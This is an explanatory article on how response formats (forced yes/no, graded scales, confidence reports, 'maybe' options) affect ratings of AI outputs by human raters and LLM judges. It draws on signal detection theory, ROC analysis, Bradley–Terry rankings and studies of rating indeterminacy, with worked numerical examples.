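# Forced choices, graded ratings and confidence reports in rating AI outputs

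## What a rating records and how ratings are used

People and language models rate AI outputs, such as chatbot replies, translations, summaries and solutions to maths problems, by judging how good they are. Some raters mark an answer acceptable or unacceptable, some pick the better of two answers, and some give a grade from 1 to 5. The response format is the set of options a rater can choose from and the instructions for choosing among them. Developers use the ratings to decide which outputs to keep, how to rank models and what to train the next model on. A format that leaves out some of what raters noticed can change those decisions.

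An LLM judge is a language model prompted to do the rating. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of the practice. It found that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

### The threshold model

Suppose a rater reads an answer and forms an impression of its quality. The impression can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, and it is noisy, so the same rater might place the same answer a little higher or lower on another day. The format offers only a few categories, each covering a band of the scale, and the rater picks the category whose band contains the impression. The borders between the bands are called thresholds. A yes/no format has one threshold, and a five-point scale has four.

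The idea comes from signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s and which became the standard account of experiments on seeing and hearing. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy describes someone peering down a street on a foggy night. The observer combines faint footsteps, a smell of perfume and a vague outline into one number, the strength of the evidence that a person is there, and answers yes when that number passes a threshold called the criterion. An observer who is expecting a friend sets the criterion low, and so makes more correct detections and more false alarms without seeing any better. Similarly, two raters can be equally good at telling good answers from bad and still approve very different shares of them.

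Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply a version of this model to LLM judges. An answer has a true quality $\theta$. The judge's impression is $\theta$ plus random noise, and the judge gives grade $k$ when the impression lies between the thresholds $\beta_k$ and $\beta_{k+1}$. With noise from the logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, the chance of a grade of at least $k$ is

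$$P(\text{grade} \ge k \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k))}.$$

An answer whose quality is exactly at the threshold has an even chance of clearing it. The number $\alpha$ sets how steeply that chance rises with quality, so a judge with a high $\alpha$ separates good answers from bad ones sharply. The chance of exactly grade $k$ is the chance of at least $k$ minus the chance of at least $k+1$. With two grades, there is only one threshold.

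Each judge has its own thresholds, so a 4 from one judge need not mean the same as a 4 from another. Choi and colleagues point out that one model may use all five points of a scale while another uses only 3, 4 and 5. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining LLM judges, therefore fits separate thresholds for each judge on a shared quality scale. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a related model with a severity term for each rater, so that a system does not score higher just because it was assigned a lenient judge. The steps between grades also need not be equal, so leaderboards that average grades as if they were make an error that more data will not fix.

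A scale can also be flawed even when the judges agree. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates severities and thresholds between grades for LLM raters, and finds that some scales have thresholds in the wrong order. In this type of model, that means some grade is not the most likely one at any level of quality. Most of the scales still showed high agreement among the raters.

Part of an LLM judge's impression can be inspected, because the judge assigns a probability to each possible next word before it prints a verdict. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) treated the probability of YES relative to NO as a continuous score, which the printed verdict reduces to a single yes or no. To check whether the score itself missed usable information, they trained a small classifier on the judge's internal activations at the moment of the verdict. They tested three open models on two sets of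 maths problems and found that the activations did contain such information. When only 5% of the answers could be reviewed, the classifier caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the YES score did, with a median of 7.4. This gain takes work to extract, because the classifier learned from labelled answers to the same kind of problem and did worse when moved to the other problem set.

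### The formats

In a forced choice, the rater must pick one option and cannot abstain or choose a middle answer. The judge prompt in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), for example, requires the model to read two responses and name A or B as the winner. A yes/no verdict on one answer is also a forced choice.

A graded rating uses an ordered scale of three or more steps. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, has the judge make a forced choice between labeling each response aligned or misaligned, and also give it a graded rating from 1 to 9. If the judge bases the label and the rating on the same impression, the label should add little information to the rating.

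Some formats include a boundary grade, an option such as "borderline", "maybe" or "tie" for items that fall between two categories. What raters mean by it is often unclear. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked follow-up questions of survey respondents who had chosen the midpoint of a scale, and found that the vast majority had no opinion and had picked the middle to save face. With LLM judges, the procedure itself can produce a tie. Zheng and colleagues had the judge compare the same two answers twice, swapping their order the second time, and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts conflicted. Such a tie shows that the judge was inconsistent, but not necessarily that it found the answers equally good.

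A confidence report is a separate statement of how sure the rater is that the verdict is right. It differs from preference strength, which is how much better one output is than another, since a rater can be certain that A is only very slightly better than B. *Asking Back* (2026) asked its judge for a confidence score with every verdict but used none of the scores in its results, on the grounds that the confidence LLMs report is a poor guide to whether they are right. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) does use confidence, which it takes from the probabilities a cheap judge gives its labels. It keeps the confident verdicts and sends the rest to a stronger judge.

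With any of these formats, evaluators must also decide whether raters score each output alone (single-answer scoring, also called pointwise or absolute rating) or see two together and choose the better one (pairwise comparison). Zheng and colleagues note that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (50 systems make 1,225 pairs), whereas single scores may miss subtle differences and may shift more when the judge model changes. A pairwise comparison also cannot record that both answers are bad, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* observes, but an absolute score can.

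### Four uses

Developers use ratings to filter outputs, keeping those that reach a threshold and discarding the rest or sending them for review. *FineInstructions* (2026), which presents a set of synthetic training data, used a judge model to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5 and kept those that scored 4 or more. This filter depends only on whether a pair scores at least 4, so the difference between a 1 and a 2 has no effect.

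In best-of-n selection, a system generates several answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest rating. Ties for the highest rating are a problem because the ratings give the system no basis for choosing among the tied answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studies this use with single scores from 0 to 100 and with pairwise verdicts of A, B or tie.

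**Ranking systems.** On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Every major AI lab uses the resulting leaderboard, and the company's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. To turn votes into a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength score $u$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at

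$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\exp(u_i) + \exp(u_j)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(u_i - u_j))}.$$

Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding the same amount to every model's score changes nothing, and a leaderboard can use any convenient zero and unit. *RSI Arena* (2026), which follows Arena's method, sets the average model at 1000 points and uses a scale on which a 100-point gap means the higher-rated model should win 64% of votes when the answers do not differ in style. A 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one.

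Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to a 1929 paper by Zermelo. Bradley and Terry published their own version in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues also show that the model describes all 4,950 pairwise win rates among 100 competitors with 99 free parameters. It cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) uses Arena votes to test the assumption that each AI model has a single score, and cites another 2026 study that found overall violations of it. The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties, but extensions of it do.

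**Training models.** Pairwise ratings are also used to train a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like an answer and guides a chatbot's training. The same formula applies, with the network's scores for two answers to one prompt replacing $u_i$ and $u_j$. Other pipelines build the training pairs from scores given to individual answers. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, accepts a preference pair only if the preferred answer scores above a threshold and the rejected one below it. If both answers score above the threshold, the toolkit drops the pair because the contrast is too weak to be of much use in training.

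### A constructed example

A made-up case illustrates how a rating format can lose information. Half of all answers are good and half are bad, and a rater has one of four impressions of each answer: sure it is good, leaning good, leaning bad, or sure it is bad. For good answers, these impressions have probabilities 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. For bad answers, the probabilities are reversed, so the rater is sure a bad answer is good 5% of the time.

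One way to compare formats is by mutual information, the average amount by which learning the rating reduces uncertainty about the true quality, measured in bits. If good and bad answers are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is one bit. A rating can remove between none of it, if the rating is unrelated to quality, and all of it, if the rating is perfect. Suppose the rater must say yes or no and follows their lean. Then 80% of the answers rated yes are good, and 80% of those rated no are bad. That leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the forced verdict supplies 0.28 bits.

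In the other, more practical comparison, the rater rates one good and one bad answer separately, and we choose the one with the higher rating, breaking ties at random. With yes/no ratings, the good answer gets a yes and the bad one a no 64% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8$). The two tie 32% of the time, and we choose the good answer in half of those ties, so we choose it 80% of the time overall.

With a graded rating, the rater can answer "good", "borderline" or "bad", and records both leaning impressions as "borderline". The rater could instead give a yes/no verdict and add a confidence report of "sure" or "unsure". The last two columns of the table are for a developer who keeps only the top-rated fifth or half of a large pool of answers, choosing at random among equal ratings.

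| Format | Information about quality | Picks the good answer | Ties | Good answers in top fifth | Good answers in top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced yes/no | 0.28 bits | 80% | 32% | 80% | 80% |
| Good / borderline / bad | 0.22 bits | 77% | 34% | 89% | 68% |
| Yes/no plus sure/unsure | 0.31 bits | 84% | 16% | 89% | 80% |

Three grades do worse than two on both of the main measures because of where the thresholds fall. "Borderline" covers 55% of all answers and combines leans in both directions, so a borderline answer is exactly as likely to be good as bad. A forced verdict records only the direction of the lean, while a confidence report also records its strength. The confidence report is equivalent to a four-grade scale because each combination of verdict and confidence matches a different one of the four impressions.

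The best scale also depends on how the ratings will be used. A developer who wants only the top fifth of answers does better with three grades than with yes/no, because raters then reserve "good" for answers they are sure about. The overall rate at which ratings pick the good answer over a bad one does not show this advantage. That rate equals the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of ranking quality. Gulati and Wunder prove that this measure averages performance over every possible cutoff, including cutoffs nobody intends to use.

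### What the example assumes

The example assumes that confidence tracks the same evidence as the verdict. In Landy's simplest account it does, because an observer is sure when the evidence lies far from the criterion and unsure when it lies close. But people also judge their confidence by other cues, such as how long they took to answer or how well they have been doing lately. On prose with no reference answer, *JEV-as-a-Judge* found that every LLM judge it tested was close to chance but still confident. If coin flips decided "sure" and "unsure" in the example, the format would fall back to 0.28 bits and 80%, no better than the bare verdict. Ties would still drop to 16%, so fewer ties don't prove that a format is better.

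The case for forcing a choice also assumes that forcing adds no noise, so that a rater who must choose will faithfully follow a slight lean. Landy notes, however, that people forced to choose between two intervals often favour one of them regardless of the signal. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers and swapped the order. GPT-4 gave consistent results 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%, although the prompt allowed a tie. In the constructed example, if every leaning verdict became a coin flip, forced yes/no would fall to 0.09 bits and pick the good answer only 68% of the time, well behind the three-grade scale. The two formats perform equally well when about 23% of leaning verdicts are coin flips, so the case for forcing a choice depends on how informative raters' weak leanings are in practice.

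Finally, every answer in the example is either good or bad, so "borderline" can only express the rater's doubt. Real items often don't fit neatly into two categories. *A signal Improvement to signal detection* (2020) makes this objection to the classical theory, using the example of a letter opener in airport baggage, which isn't a weapon but shares some of a weapon's features. It argues that forcing such objects into two categories can lose information about threats. The same problem arises with AI outputs. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges score students' solutions against a rubric that gives partial credit. For a solution that deserves half marks, "borderline" is the right answer, and a forced yes or no will be wrong.

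## Human detection experiments with yes/no answers, forced choices and confidence ratings

Psychologists compared response formats in experiments on seeing, hearing and memory decades before people began rating AI outputs. In a detection experiment, the experimenter decides on each trial whether to present a signal, such as a faint tone in noise, and so knows which answers are right. Researchers can therefore measure how much of the information an observer picked up is recorded by each format.

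### Sensitivity and the criterion

An observer who says yes to 78% of the signals has not necessarily heard them well, since someone who always says yes scores 100%. We also need the false-alarm rate, the share of trials without a signal on which the observer says yes. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

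The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. $d'$ is the distance between the average impressions with and without a signal, measured in standard deviations of the noise. An observer with a $d'$ of zero cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart.

Landy gives an example with 60 signal trials and 60 no-signal trials. The observer has 47 hits (78.3%) and 21 false alarms (35%), so $d' = 0.784 - (-0.385) = 1.169$. The false-alarm rate also places the criterion 0.385 standard deviations above the average no-signal impression. A neutral criterion, halfway between the signal and no-signal averages, would be at 0.585, so this observer tends towards answering yes.

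A stricter observer with the same $d'$ but a criterion of 1 would detect 57% of the signals and raise false alarms on only 16% of the other trials. Landy's observer says yes on 57% of all trials and the stricter one on 36%, yet they are right almost equally often (72% and 70%).

A strict criterion need not be a mistake. The best place for it depends on how common signals are and what errors cost, and Landy derives the criterion with the highest expected payoff:

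$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\left[\ln\frac{P(N)}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{V_N}{V_S}\right].$$

Here $P(S)$ and $P(N)$ are the shares of trials with and without a signal, $V_N$ is how much better a correct no is than a false alarm, and $V_S$ is how much better a hit is than a miss. If signals come on one trial in ten and both kinds of error are equally bad, Landy's observer should raise the criterion from 0.585 to about 2.46, and would then say yes to only 10% of the signals. If missing a signal is nine times as bad as a false alarm, that offsets the rarity of signals and the criterion returns to 0.585. Airport baggage screeners have reason both to raise the criterion, because bombs are very rare, and to lower it, because missing one is a disaster.

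### One point or a whole curve

A session of yes/no answers gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which together make a single point on a graph of hits against false alarms. If the observer becomes more lenient but no more sensitive, the point moves up and to the right along a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A more sensitive observer's curve bends closer to the top left corner, where all signals are hits and there are no false alarms.

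Tracing the curve with yes/no answers takes several blocks of trials, with the experimenter changing the instructions, the payoffs or the share of signals between them. A confidence scale needs only one block. The experimenter first counts only the highest grade as a yes, then the highest two grades, and so on, and each cutoff gives a point on the curve. *An efficient non-parametric analysis of recognition memory* demonstrates this method on a memory test with 100 old items and 100 new ones. A single set of ratings on a six-point scale gives five points.

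This shortcut assumes that people can keep several criteria in mind without judging any worse. Egan, Schulman and Greenberg (1959) tested that assumption in *Operating Characteristics Determined by Binary Decisions and by Ratings*. Listeners had to detect a tone in noise. For the binary decisions, they answered yes or no under instructions to be strict, moderate or lax. For the ratings, they graded how confident they were that the tone had been present. The two methods gave very similar curves, which suggests that grading confidence reduced the listeners' sensitivity little, if at all.

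The constructed example with four impressions shows how much area the extra points add. Counting down from "sure it is good" gives the points (0.05, 0.40), (0.20, 0.80) and (0.60, 0.95), where the first number is the false-alarm rate and the second is the hit rate. The area under straight lines joining these points to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the graph is 0.84. A forced yes/no keeps only the middle point, which reduces the area to 0.80. The scale with "borderline" keeps only the outer two points, and its area is 0.77 because it loses the middle point, which is the furthest from the diagonal line of pure guessing.

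Real ratings show a similar pattern. Hanley and McNeil (1982) report ratings of 109 CT images, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale whose middle grade marks the boundary between normal and abnormal.

| Rating | Normal images | Abnormal images | False-alarm rate with the cutoff here | Hit rate with the cutoff here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely abnormal | 2 | 33 | 3% | 65% |
| Probably abnormal | 11 | 11 | 22% | 86% |
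| Questionable | 6 | 2 | 33% | 90% |
| Probably normal | 6 | 2 | 43% | 94% |
| Definitely normal | 33 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The area under this curve is 0.89. If we merge the grades into two, with "probably abnormal" or worse counting as a yes, it drops to 0.82. A reader who had only two options might have drawn the line elsewhere, so 0.82 measures the loss from merging the grades, not the accuracy of yes/no reading. The entire gain from 0.82 to 0.89 comes from the reader's reported confidence, the distinction between "definitely" and "probably". The middle option, "questionable", adds nothing because it and "probably normal" each contain six normal images and two abnormal ones, so merging them leaves the area unchanged. With only eight images in each of those two grades, that could easily be luck.

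The reader also put 71 of the 109 images in the two extreme grades. *Optimal use of rating scales in ROC analysis* (Dawood, Todd-Pokropek and colleagues, 1990) describes this habit as a major problem in such studies, because having few responses in the middle of the scale leaves parts of the ROC curve with little data. Replacing the five grades with a continuous scale, on which observers chose a point with a mouse, helped only to a limited extent.

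The full curve also tests the assumption behind $d'$ that impressions vary equally with and without a signal. If they do, plotting the $z$ scores of the two rates instead of the rates gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, gathered curves from experiments on vision, memory and animal learning and from practical fields such as medical imaging and weather forecasting. The lines were consistently straight, but their slopes generally ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. In the vision experiment that produced the first curves from ratings, four observers used a six-point scale to report flashes of light, and their slopes were 0.71, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.89. A slope below 1 means that impressions vary more when the signal is present.

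That makes a single yes/no point hard to interpret. Take an observer with a slope of 0.72 whose average impressions with and without a signal differ by 1.5 standard deviations of the no-signal noise. The formula gives a $d'$ of 1.22 with the criterion at 0.5 and 1.50 with the criterion at 1.5, so being stricter is enough to make the observer appear more sensitive. Swets therefore prefers measures such as the area under the curve, which allow the slope to vary.

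### The area theorem and choosing between two

In two-alternative forced choice, each trial contains two stimuli, one with the signal and one without, and the observer must say which has it. The stimuli may appear one after the other or side by side on a screen. In 1964 David Green proved that an unbiased observer's proportion correct in this task equals the area under the yes/no ROC curve.

The four-impression example shows why. When a rater compares a random good answer with a random bad one, there is a 0.40 probability that the rater is sure the good one is good. The bad one then gets a lower impression 95% of the time and the same impression 5% of the time. If ties are broken at random, the rater picks correctly 97.5% of the time, so this case contributes $0.40 \times 0.975 = 0.39$ to the chance of a correct pick. The other three impressions of the good answer contribute 0.35, 0.09 and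 0.01 in the same way, for a total of 0.84. If we slice the area under the curve into horizontal strips, one for each step up in the hit rate, the strips have these four areas. The height of a strip is the chance that a good answer produces a given impression, and its average width is the chance that the rater then picks correctly.

This argument does not require bell curves or equal variances. For the CT images, it means a reader shown one random normal image and one random abnormal image would pick the abnormal one about 89% of the time, provided that seeing them side by side did not change the reader's impression of each.

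Forced choice removes most of the criterion problem because the observer doesn't have to decide how much evidence is enough to say yes. Someone who needs strong evidence before saying yes can still tell which of two impressions is stronger. The observer also gets two pieces of evidence, which multiplies $d'$ by $\sqrt{2}$ under the standard assumptions. Landy's observer, who could be right at most 72% of the time in the yes/no task with equally common signals, would be right 80% of the time when choosing between two. The observer's senses are equally sharp in both tasks, so comparing the two percentages directly would wrongly suggest that pairwise judges are more perceptive.

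Forced choices can still be biased by a preference for one position. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* distinguishes this position bias from the criterion bias of judgments on single items. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* adds that forced choice is free of criterion effects only if the observer would pick each interval equally often when there is no signal. Otherwise performance looks too good when the signal is in the favoured interval. Suppose Landy's observer chooses the second interval unless the first is stronger by at least half a standard deviation. The observer is then right 88% of the time when the signal comes second and 68% when it comes first. The average is 78%, only slightly below the unbiased 80%, so putting the signal in each position equally often removes most of the error. Always putting the signal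 second would badly overstate the observer's sensitivity.

People choosing between two options can also rate their confidence in the choice. In hearing aid fitting, a listener usually just says which of two aids is better. Levitt, Neuman and Oden (1995), in *Combining ratings and paired comparisons in hearing aid evaluation*, report that also asking for a confidence rating makes these comparisons more efficient, and they provide a method for combining the two answers.

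### How many categories people can use

Four grades carry more information about the rated items than two, and Garner (1960) examined how far this gain continues in *Rating Scales, Discriminability, and Information Transmission*. A scale with $k$ grades can transmit at most $\log_2 k$ bits per rating, which is 1 bit for two grades, 2.8 for seven and 4.3 for twenty. People transmit less than this because their ratings are noisy, but Garner suggested that it still takes more than 20 categories to get the most information out of raters.

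Other researchers settled on far fewer categories. In a well-known 1956 article, George Miller put the number of things people can tell apart at about seven, plus or minus two, and in 1970 Green and Rao found little to gain beyond six or seven categories. Small numbers are attractive partly because a few grades can capture most of the impression behind a rating. If impressions follow a bell curve and the thresholds between grades are optimal, a two-grade rating can have a correlation of 0.80 with the underlying impression. Three grades raise that to 0.90, four to 0.94 and seven to 0.98. A finer scale can add only a little more, and raters may easily lose that much if they find it harder to use.

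In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 respondents, mostly students at the University of Leicester, to rate five aspects of the service, such as promptness, at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each respondent used every scale from 2 to 11 points and a 101-point scale from 0 to 100, in random order. One to three weeks later, 129 filled in the questionnaire again. For each scale, the table shows the correlation between the two sets of ratings and respondents' scores, out of 100, for how well the scale let them express their feelings.

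| Points on the scale | Test–retest reliability | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 76.0 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 79.3 |

Scales with 7 to 10 points were the most reliable. The 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than the 8- and 9-point scales, even though respondents felt it let them express their feelings best. They also found it the slowest and hardest to use. Preston and Colman recommend scales of 7, 9 or 10 points in general, and accept 5 or even 3 when raters are short of time.

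Three-point scales did slightly worse than two-point scales on several measures, including reliability and the ability to separate satisfied customers from dissatisfied ones. That fits the constructed example, in which a borderline grade mixed weak leanings in both directions. But the differences were not statistically significant, and three-point scales did clearly better on another measure, the correlation of single ratings with the combined score from all the scales.

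The differences between scales were modest overall, and the study's design probably made them smaller. Preston and Colman added up the five answers on each scale and compared the total with respondents' overall opinion of the shop or restaurant. Five two-point answers make a total with six possible values, so even the shortest scale allowed some degrees of opinion. The two-point totals correlated at 0.83 with the overall opinion, compared with 0.89 for the best scales, and the difference was not significant. A single yes or no about one chatbot answer is not added to other answers, so it has only two possible values.

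### When people may decline to choose

All of these formats require an answer. Dhar and Simonson (2003), in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, studied what happens when consumers may decline to pick any product. The option to decline took a disproportionate share from compromise products, those in the middle on price and quality, and from products that were average in every respect. Declining therefore did more than remove random guesses, which would have left the remaining choices favouring the same products. Dhar and Simonson's explanation is that people who are unsure what they want pick a compromise when they have to pick something, and decline when they can.

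Forcing a choice can reverse a ranking when undecided people favor one option. Suppose 40 out of 100 people prefer product A, 25 prefer product B, and 35 can't decide. If the undecided choose at random when forced, A wins by about 57 to 43, and forcing the choice does little harm. If they all choose B because it seems safer, B wins by 60 to 40. Letting them decline would show A ahead by 40 to 25. A comparison of two chatbot replies has no middle product, but undecided raters may have another default, such as the longer reply or the one shown first.

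Dhar and Simonson also found that the option to decline strengthened the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product draws people to a similar but better one. There is more reason to doubt that this finding carries over to other settings. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) note that experiments on the effect usually describe products by a few numbers, such as a picture-quality score and a price for each of two televisions, whereas shoppers look at the screens. They identify only five studies that found the effect with less stylized products, and report that they could not replicate any of them. Raters who read two full replies are more like these shoppers, because they see what they are judging.

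### Moving criteria and known answers

People's criteria shift, although the calculations so far assume they stay fixed. According to Landy, when signals become rarer or errors are penalized more heavily, people move the criterion in the right direction but by less than the formula gives. Landy also cites evidence that the criterion drifts within a single block of trials. Drift makes observers look less sensitive than they are. In an extreme case, if an observer with a $d'$ of 2 spends half the session with the criterion at 0 and the other half with it at 2, the pooled trials give 74% hits, 26% false alarms and a $d'$ of only 1.28. Someone who rates chatbot answers for a week may drift in the same way, becoming stricter after a run of good ones. Pairwise comparison reduces the problem somewhat because the rater judges both answers at the same time.

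Hit rates, $d'$ and ROC curves all require known right answers, which is a harder problem for rating AI outputs. In a brain-scan study that Swets describes, twelve radiologists read 136 cases. The researchers had selected these partly because they could establish the truth about each patient, using tissue samples for the 84 abnormal cases and eight months of follow-up for the 52 normal ones. Preston and Colman had no such outside check on whether a restaurant's service was good, and used each respondent's own overall rating instead. Evaluators of summaries or advice usually lack an outside check too. They often take the majority verdict of several human raters as the right answer, which counts the minority as mistaken even when both readings of an item are reasonable.

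## A forced yes or no compared with marking every reasonable answer

Developers who want to replace human raters with an LLM judge usually treat the majority human label as the correct answer for each item in a sample, and pick the judge that matches it most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this procedure can select the wrong judge. Raters must give one label even when they consider two reasonable, and a judge that also considers both reasonable may give the other one, which counts as a mismatch.

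### Items with more than one reasonable rating

Guerdan and colleagues use the term rating indeterminacy for cases where the item and the instructions allow more than one rating. Suppose raters must judge whether the comment "Well done, genius" is toxic. It is praise from a friend but probably an insult from a stranger, and the raters see only the words. Definitions can also be loose. One task in the study describes a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and people differ on what counts as any of these. Some people will disagree even when they have all the context and understand the definition the same way.

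When raters must answer yes or no, their votes can split for two different reasons. Missing context or loose definitions may make both answers reasonable to the same person, or the raters may disagree in principle, with each seeing only one reasonable answer.

A response set consists of all the options that a rater considers reasonable for an item. Under the study's forced-choice instructions, raters choose the "ONE option that best applies", while under its response-set instructions they mark "ALL options that could reasonably apply". If the options are Yes and No, a rater can mark only Yes, only No, or both, so the response set shows whether a rater who favors one answer also considers the other reasonable.

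### What a forced vote leaves out

In an example from Guerdan and colleagues, 20% of raters consider only Yes reasonable, 50% consider only No reasonable, and 30% consider both reasonable. If everyone has to choose one answer and the last group splits evenly, 35% vote Yes and 65% vote No, even though half of the raters consider Yes reasonable.

In matrix form, $\theta$ lists the shares of raters with each response set, and each column of $F$ gives the votes of raters with one of those sets. The forced votes $O$ are then

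$$O = F\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.5 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 \\ 0.65 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To find how many raters consider each option reasonable, we count each undecided rater under both Yes and No. That gives 50% for Yes and 80% for No, which add up to more than 100% because the 30% of raters who accept both are counted twice.

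In another group, nobody is undecided, and 35% consider only Yes reasonable while 65% consider only No reasonable. The votes are again 35% Yes and 65% No. If a website removes comments that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic, it should remove the comment judged by the group with undecided raters, where the share is 50%, and keep the one judged by the group without them, where it is 35%. The votes on the two comments are identical, so collecting more would not show which one to remove.

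A forced vote can greatly understate how many raters consider Yes reasonable. If 35% vote Yes and 65% vote No, and raters who find both answers reasonable split evenly, the share who consider Yes reasonable could be anywhere from 35% to 70%. If we don't know how those raters split, the share could be as high as 100%, because every No vote might have come from someone who found Yes just as reasonable.

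Guerdan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If raters make no slips and each option can be someone's only reasonable answer, we can recover the response sets from the votes if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning that no possible response set contains more than one option. The proof works by comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Two vote totals cannot determine the three shares of raters who are sure of Yes, sure of No and undecided, even if we know how undecided raters vote. For example, 30 undecided raters who split evenly produce the same totals as 15 raters who are sure of Yes and 15 who are sure of No.

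### When adding "Maybe" helps

For a yes/no question, the evaluator can fix this by adding a third option, "Maybe", and telling raters to choose it exactly when they consider both Yes and No reasonable. Each response set then has its own option, so the votes in the example become 20% Yes, 50% No and 30% Maybe, without losing information. In a pairwise comparison, an equally clearly defined "tie" option can serve the same purpose.

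Without a definition of "Maybe", a rater who leans towards Yes might regard both "Yes" and "Maybe" as acceptable answers, and the new format would be indeterminate too. Other raters might use "Maybe" to mean that they have no opinion, as most of the survey respondents who picked a midpoint did in the study by Sturgis, Roberts and Smith.

When a question has three options, a single "Maybe" does not show which of them a rater considers reasonable. In natural language inference, raters read a short text and a statement, and decide whether the text shows that the statement is correct (entailment), shows that it is incorrect (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Those options can form seven response sets: three with one option, three with two, and one with all three. A single "Maybe" would combine the four sets that have more than one option. If 30% of raters chose it, an evaluator looking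 for contradictions would not know whether all or none of them considered "contradiction" reasonable.

A complete fix would need a separate label for each response set, and $k$ options can form $2^k - 1$ of them, so a five-point scale would need 31 labels. Guerdan and colleagues used a collection of news summaries that eight people had rated from 1 to 5. Eight ratings are far too few to estimate the shares of 31 response sets, so they reduced the scale to two options and counted 4 and 5 as positive. If raters hesitate only between neighbouring grades, nine labels would be enough, one for each grade and one for each gap between grades. But those labels couldn't record the response of a rater who thinks an answer deserves either a 1 or a 5, depending on how one reads the question.

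### How agreement can favour the wrong judge

An evaluator can also estimate an LLM judge's response sets by asking it to rate the same item many times. Guerdan and colleagues construct an example with two judges to show how forced choices can mislead. In the table, the first three columns give the response sets, and "undecided vote" is the answer that someone who accepts both options gives when forced to choose one.

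| | Only Yes | Only No | Both | Undecided vote | Forced votes, Yes / No | Yes reasonable | No reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 40% | 50% | 10% | No | 40% / 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Judge A | 40% | 50% | 10% | Yes | 50% / 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Judge B | 0% | 60% | 40% | Yes | 40% / 60% | 40% | 100% |

Judge B reproduces the human votes exactly, so any comparison of vote shares ranks it first. But judge A has the same response sets as the human raters and differs only in which answer it picks when both are reasonable. A filter that removes items when at least 45% of response sets include Yes would make the same decision with judge A as with the human raters, and the opposite decision with judge B.

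This kind of error can occur only when people and judges resolve their indecision differently. In simulations with 50 artificial judges, Guerdan and colleagues found that all the agreement measures selected about equally good judges when people and judges favoured the same side, but measures based on the majority label did badly when they favoured opposite sides.

### The experiment

The main experiment used 11 rating tasks from existing datasets. One was about whether online comments were toxic, three were about inferences from short texts, five were about qualities of machine-written text such as fluency and factual accuracy, and two were about replies in a conversation. Each task had about 200 items, with at least three human ratings per item and up to 100 in some of the inference tasks. Nine commercial LLMs were the judges (the August 2025 version of the paper lists eight, including GPT-3.5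 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Each judge rated every item ten times with forced-choice instructions and ten times with response-set instructions.

The sensitivity parameter, $\beta$, links the two formats. It is the probability that a rater who chose the negative option when forced would also have accepted the positive one. In the toxicity example, 15 of the 65 No votes came from undecided raters, so $\beta$ is 0.23. In the group where nobody is undecided, it is 0. The share of raters who consider Yes reasonable is the share who voted Yes plus $\beta$ times the share who voted No, which gives $0.35 + 0.23 \times 0.65 = 0.50$. A $\beta$ of 0.08 would be enough to put the comment above the 40% threshold.

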